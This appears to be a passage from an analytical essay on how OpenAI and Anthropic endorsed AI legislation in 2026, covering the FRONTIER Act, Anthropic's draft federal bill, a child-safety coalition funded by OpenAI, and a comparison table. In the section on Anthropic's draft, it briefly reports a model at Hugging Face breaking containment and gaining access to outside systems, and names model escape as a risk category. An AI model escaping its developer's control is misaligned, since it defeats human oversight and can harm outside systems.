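OpenAI soon extended its support for audits to federal legislation. The FRONTIER Act, sponsored by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would require an independent organisation to decide whether a developer's safety protocols were rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. Chris Lehane endorsed this provision at a meeting with legislators in September 2026. According to CBS News, this was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment.

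An audit of this kind could constrain OpenAI more than the one it had accepted in Illinois. Scott Wisor, policy director of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the Illinois law, told Dougherty that its auditors would check only whether a company followed its own framework. A company could pass while releasing a dangerous model. The federal auditor would have to judge the framework itself. How much that would constrain OpenAI depends on who chose the auditor and what counted as an acceptable risk, but on its face OpenAI endorsed a stricter requirement than those it already had to meet.

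Critics doubted this support because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reported that the group was spending millions of dollars to influence at least 48 congressional races. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, and its founders gave the group another $50 million. The Brockmans' gift was about eight times the roughly $3 million that, according to Futurism, OpenAI spent on lobbying in 2025.

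Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, a group formed to oppose Leading the Future, told Reuters that some industry leaders "pay lip service to regulation" because they know what the public wants. Electing opponents of regulation would make the FRONTIER Act less likely to pass, so OpenAI's endorsement of part of it would carry less risk for the company.

OpenAI replied that the Brockmans had given the money in a personal capacity. Greg Brockman had written in 2025 that being in favour of AI "does not mean being anti-regulation". Leading the Future said it wanted a strong national framework.

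These replies are partly convincing. OpenAI and Leading the Future both favour a single national standard, and a group can oppose undue delay without opposing audits. But two of the candidates Leading the Future funds, Julia Letlow and Amanda McKinney, went further and campaigned against "heavy-handed" regulation of AI. Brockman also signed the White House safety accord on OpenAI's behalf, which makes it harder to separate his political spending from the company.

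The extent of OpenAI's connection with Leading the Future is disputed. On 1 June the company wrote that it did not direct the group or have visibility into its operations. Transformer reported that Lehane was among those who advised on setting up the group, and OpenAI confirmed that he had been consulted but said he had no current role. Transformer also published messages in which Nathan Leamer, who runs the affiliated non-profit Build American AI, named OpenAI as one of his project's four funders and wrote that the corporate funders "all have a say". Leading the Future denied ever receiving money from OpenAI. Leamer's messages show that someone inside the operation thought of OpenAI as a funder, but he may have been using the company's name as shorthand for Brockman's. Lehane's early advice is firmer evidence of a link, because OpenAI doesn't deny it.

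OpenAI's employees were among those who wanted the relationship clarified. They pressed Lehane about it at a tense meeting in May, and after the June statement one researcher was glad to have something to show congressional staff. Leading the Future softened its position on some state laws. It endorsed New York's RAISE Act after spending millions to oppose the act's sponsor, Alex Bores, and Build American AI endorsed SB 315. Both bills had already passed by then, so the groups gave up nothing by endorsing them.

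In September the New York Times reported that the Brockmans had backed out of a pledge to give Leading the Future another $25 million. If the report is correct, their withdrawal is better evidence of a change of mind than either endorsement. The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

Anthropic faced similar doubts in October 2026, when Politico published a draft bill that the company had been showing to congressional offices. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of doing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Mother Jones, which relayed Politico's report, added that only the Commerce Department could intervene and that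 the bill could override stronger state laws.

A law that lets the government block models could be very costly to a company that sells them. The draft limited that cost by setting a high threshold and requiring the Commerce Department to persuade a court. It might even have left Anthropic better protected than before. According to the blogger thezvi, the government could already take a model down in practice, and had shown this with Anthropic's Fable 5 through an improvised process. Anthropic was therefore agreeing to a serious restriction if the alternative was no rules at all, but asking for a fair hearing if the alternative was unpredictable government intervention.

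Safety advocates thought the terms were too weak. thezvi considered the draft weaker overall than the FRONTIER Act and argued that in an emergency the government must be able to stop a model first and go to court afterwards. The developer would also choose the evaluator whose assessment the government relied on. thezvi suspected that Anthropic was putting its business interests first.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft turned an existing policy proposal into legislative language and did not include everything Anthropic wanted. Cimino said the company had taken the threshold directly from California law, and that it wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency but guard against abuse of a substantial power. Cimino added that states would keep their laws on child protection, whistleblowers and liability, and that some members of Congress would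 not support a bill that did nothing to limit regulation.

The defence of the threshold is unconvincing. In California, a similar threshold helps to determine which dangers a developer must plan for and disclose, so a high number leaves some smaller dangers out of a document. In Anthropic's draft, the threshold determines when the government can stop a model, so a high number could leave officials unable to use that power against a model likely to kill 30 people.

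Some of the criticism went too far, however. thezvi argued that the thresholds were too high because they would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which plainly needed reporting. But Cimino said the draft required a report whenever a model broke containment and gained access to outside systems, as happened at Hugging Face. The objection still applies to the threshold for blocking a model. Mother Jones wrote that the government could not regulate a model that threatened only a few people, while Cimino said the threshold did not affect the government's other tools, including its national security powers.

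Anthropic promised to revise the draft. It said it would reconsider the thresholds, look for ways to stop developers from choosing evaluators for their leniency, and clarify that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. thezvi welcomed the draft's provision allowing a court to halt a developer's internal use of a model, but still thought the bill unacceptable. Anthropic had shared the draft with only a few congressional offices, so it received the criticism before most legislators had any reason to take a position.

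### The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition

OpenAI's campaign for child-safety rules in California began publicly. In 2025 its lobbyists had opposed a bill on children's use of chatbots, which the advocacy group Common Sense Media sponsored and Governor Newsom vetoed. OpenAI and Common Sense Media then each proposed a ballot initiative, and on 9 January 2026 they merged the two into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) presented the act as the most comprehensive effort of its kind in the country. The act would have required companies to estimate users' ages, banned advertising aimed at children, given parents more control, and had independent auditors check compliance every year.

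Some of this would have required little change from OpenAI, since it introduced its own age-prediction system that month. In KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*, Lehane said working with Common Sense Media would help build the trust a company needs for its "societal license" to operate. Critics pointed to a more direct benefit to OpenAI, because the measure would limit families' ability to sue. Gizmodo noted that Sam Altman heads a company offering age-verification services, but gave no evidence that the measure would have brought that company business.

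The dispute over disclosure concerned the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, which lawyers working for OpenAI had founded, according to Futurism. In March the coalition emailed child-safety organisations asking them to endorse policies such as age verification and limits on advertising to children. The San Francisco Standard reported that OpenAI fully funded the coalition, but that many of the emails did not make this clear and the coalition's website did not mention the company. Some organisations learned of OpenAI's role only after they had given their support, and at least two withdrew. One non-profit leader called the emails "pretty misleading". Josh Golin of the advocacy group Fairplay found out earlier and declined to join, saying that OpenAI should not write its own rules for dealing with children.

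The secrecy was only partial. Anyone who followed the January announcement knew that OpenAI was behind the proposed law. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence* records that NBC Bay Area reported the company was joining the coalition. But people who receive a request from an unfamiliar group can't be expected to search the news for its funder. When the organisations had to decide, the coalition looked like a front group, meaning one that appears independent but is funded or run by an interested party.

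OpenAI did not answer Gizmodo's questions. In a statement to the Standard, coalition members and an OpenAI executive said they were fighting for the country's strictest law on AI and child safety, according to the French report *Le groupe qui milite en faveur de l'obligation de vérification de l'âge*. Their statement defends the policy but doesn't explain why the emails left out who was paying.

Other advocates had meanwhile asked OpenAI to withdraw the ballot measure. EPIC and its allies wrote that a company with OpenAI's record "does not get to write the rules". After critics argued that the matter belonged in the legislature, OpenAI and Common Sense Media halted the initiative, according to the California State Assembly. Three legislators then wrote their own bill, SB 1119. They included Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had written the bill that OpenAI's lobbyists opposed in 2025, and Steve Padilla,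 who had objected to putting the ballot measure into the state constitution.

OpenAI (2026) supported SB 1119 in a letter to Newsom on 28 August and cited its own leadership on the abandoned measure. California State Senate's *A Victory for Children* reports that the legislature passed the bill with bipartisan support. OpenAI ended up backing age checks, audits and advertising limits in a bill written by elected legislators, which it could have done from the start.

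### How the cases compare

| Measure and endorser | Cost to the endorser | Openness about its role | Fit with related spending | Other developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, Anthropic | Potentially high, because of liability | Open | No known conflict | Google, Meta and OpenAI objected |
| SB 53, Anthropic | Low | Open | Good | OpenAI sought other ways to comply |
| SB 3444, OpenAI | A net gain | Open | No known conflict | Anthropic opposed it |
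| FRONTIER Act audits, OpenAI | Uncertain, possibly substantial | Open | Poor, if its president's gift counts | Anthropic had backed audits in Illinois |
| Draft federal bill, Anthropic | Depends on the threshold and the courts | Private until Politico published it | Mixed | OpenAI also wanted one national standard |
| Child-safety coalition, OpenAI | Low to moderate, with possible legal protection | Open about the measure, not about who funded the coalition | Good: it pledged $10 million | No clear position |

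Professionals were most critical of measures that would have protected the endorser. OpenAI endorsed SB 3444, the child-safety initiative and SB 315 within months of each other. The first two drew complaints about limits on lawsuits, while its support for SB 315 drew very little criticism. Sacks's attack on Anthropic is an exception, since SB 53 gave the company no such protection. The overall pattern suggests that people who know the subject judge a developer's endorsement by reading the bill, which undecided people are much less likely to do.

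The child-safety organisations come closest to showing how disclosure changes a decision. They accepted a set of proposals, then learned who was funding the campaign, and at least two changed their minds although the proposals were the same. Naming the donors also made messages less persuasive in the experiments on attack advertising. But the organisations had also learned that they had been misled, and they might have changed their minds for that reason even if the hidden funder had been a charity. Golin's refusal is clearer evidence that OpenAI's involvement itself mattered, though it is only one case, and Golin already knew the subject well.

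OpenAI has itself insisted that advocacy groups' funding matters. In 2025 it subpoenaed Encode and other small groups that had criticised its restructuring plans, because it suspected that competitors were funding them. Its lawyer Ann O'Leary said the aim was to expose conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. By that standard, the coalition's emails should have named OpenAI. Anthropic's unpublished draft is less concerning, because the congressional offices that received it knew who had sent it, even if the public did not.

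Anthropic's spending doesn't fully match its proposals either. Public First Action, the advocacy group it funds, opposes federal preemption, and Amodei has called preemption "too blunt", yet Anthropic's draft bill would have overridden some state laws. Cimino explains that Anthropic would accept narrow preemption in return for a strong national standard. That would reconcile the two positions if the standard were strong, but thezvi thought it was not. Anthropic made its gifts to the group as a company, so it cannot call them personal, the way OpenAI describes Brockman's. The conflict over Leading the Future is nevertheless sharper, because that group was trying to elect opponents of strict regulation while OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory rules.

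The two rivals' disagreement was more informative than their agreement. Anthropic opposed SB 3444 even though the bill would have given both companies legal protection, which gave outsiders a good reason to read it closely. Both companies' support for SB 315 could have meant that they accepted real scrutiny, or that they welcomed a law whose auditors would hold them only to frameworks they had written themselves. TechNet's objection to the audits suggests that some of the industry expected them to be a burden.
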